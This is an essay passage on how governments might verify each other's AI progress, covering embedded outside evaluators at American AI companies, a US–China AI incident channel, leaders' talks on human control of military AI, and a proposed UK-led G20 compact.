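No international system of this kind exists yet. The nearest equivalent is a set of private arrangements in the United States. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI sets the scope of the work, can redact confidential information and can ask them to delay publication.

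Fudenberg and Koh see embedded evaluators as a way to shorten the delay before competitors learn about each other's internal models. A reliable statement of how fast a company is advancing may be enough for this, even if it leaves out the company's methods. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is one such statement, and it is more credible to Beijing than a claim from the company itself.

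But it is also alarming. Anthropic's redactions reflect the same conflict between offering proof and keeping secrets that makes arms control rare. Evaluators inside two American companies also reveal nothing about Chinese models or military use. A Chinese official may doubt that evaluators whom an American company let in would report everything China wanted to know.

The governments themselves mostly just talk to each other. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. If a large computing project failed and its owner suspected sabotage, the channel could let the two governments speak before anyone retaliated. But a guilty government would deny the sabotage as firmly as an innocent one. The channel would be more reassuring if the two countries also agreed to share technical evidence about the failure.

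President Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for joint guardrails but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. As a result, neither government learned much about the other's models or got a promise whose exact terms it could check.

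In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Because the United States and China both belong to the G20, the compact could eventually bring Chinese companies under the same kind of outside scrutiny as American ones.

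Requiring companies to disclose such information is still only a proposal, and its value to a worried government would depend on what they had to disclose and who could check it. A report that a model had caused an accident might not show how capable the model was. If a company reported that its model could break into military networks, other governments would learn a great deal about the model's capabilities, so the company and its own government have a strong reason to keep such reports vague.
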